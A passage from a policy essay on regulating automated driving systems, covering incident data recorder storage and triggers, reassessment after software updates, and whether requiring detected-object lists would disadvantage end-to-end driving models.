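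Storage is also a concern, because a 14-second uncompressed recording from sixteen cameras takes up about 14 gigabytes at the rate calculated earlier. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026) describes recorders that are expected to keep mainly camera images, partly because of the volume of data. The image resolution they need was still being debated in June 2026.

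Associations of vehicle and parts manufacturers have also objected to using sudden deceleration as a recording trigger for heavy vehicles. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argue that it is an unreliable sign of a crash and occurs too often for a recorder that must keep data for months. The objection is reasonable for crash recording, but a recorder triggered only by crashes would miss cases of masking in which the system detects something late, brakes hard and avoids a collision. A test vehicle with more storage could keep the deceleration trigger even if production vehicles don't.

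Repeating the assessment after every software update would add costs. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles based on how companies manage data, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need new approval. This would be cheaper, but the assessor would get evidence about the company's procedures instead of the updated car's perception. Testing the car on a small set of newly sampled scenes after each major update would be a reasonable compromise.

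The most difficult objection is that a law requiring a list of detected objects would favour staged systems and might rule out end-to-end models that drive better. Developers could also comply by adding a list that has little effect on the path, as in the UniAD test described earlier.

In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider end-to-end systems separately. It cited limited insight into their decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding causes after an accident. Japan suggested discussing specific requirements before amending the rules. The group's mandate is to draft performance-based, technology-neutral proposals by January 2029.

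A rule can meet those conditions and still require evidence that the car acted for the right reason. For example, it could require the car to pass a counterfactual test like the earlier one with the pedestrian and the litter bin, which an assessor can run on any architecture without seeing the code. To make the stronger claim that the car recognised the pedestrian as a pedestrian, a developer could submit either object logs or evidence from inside the model.
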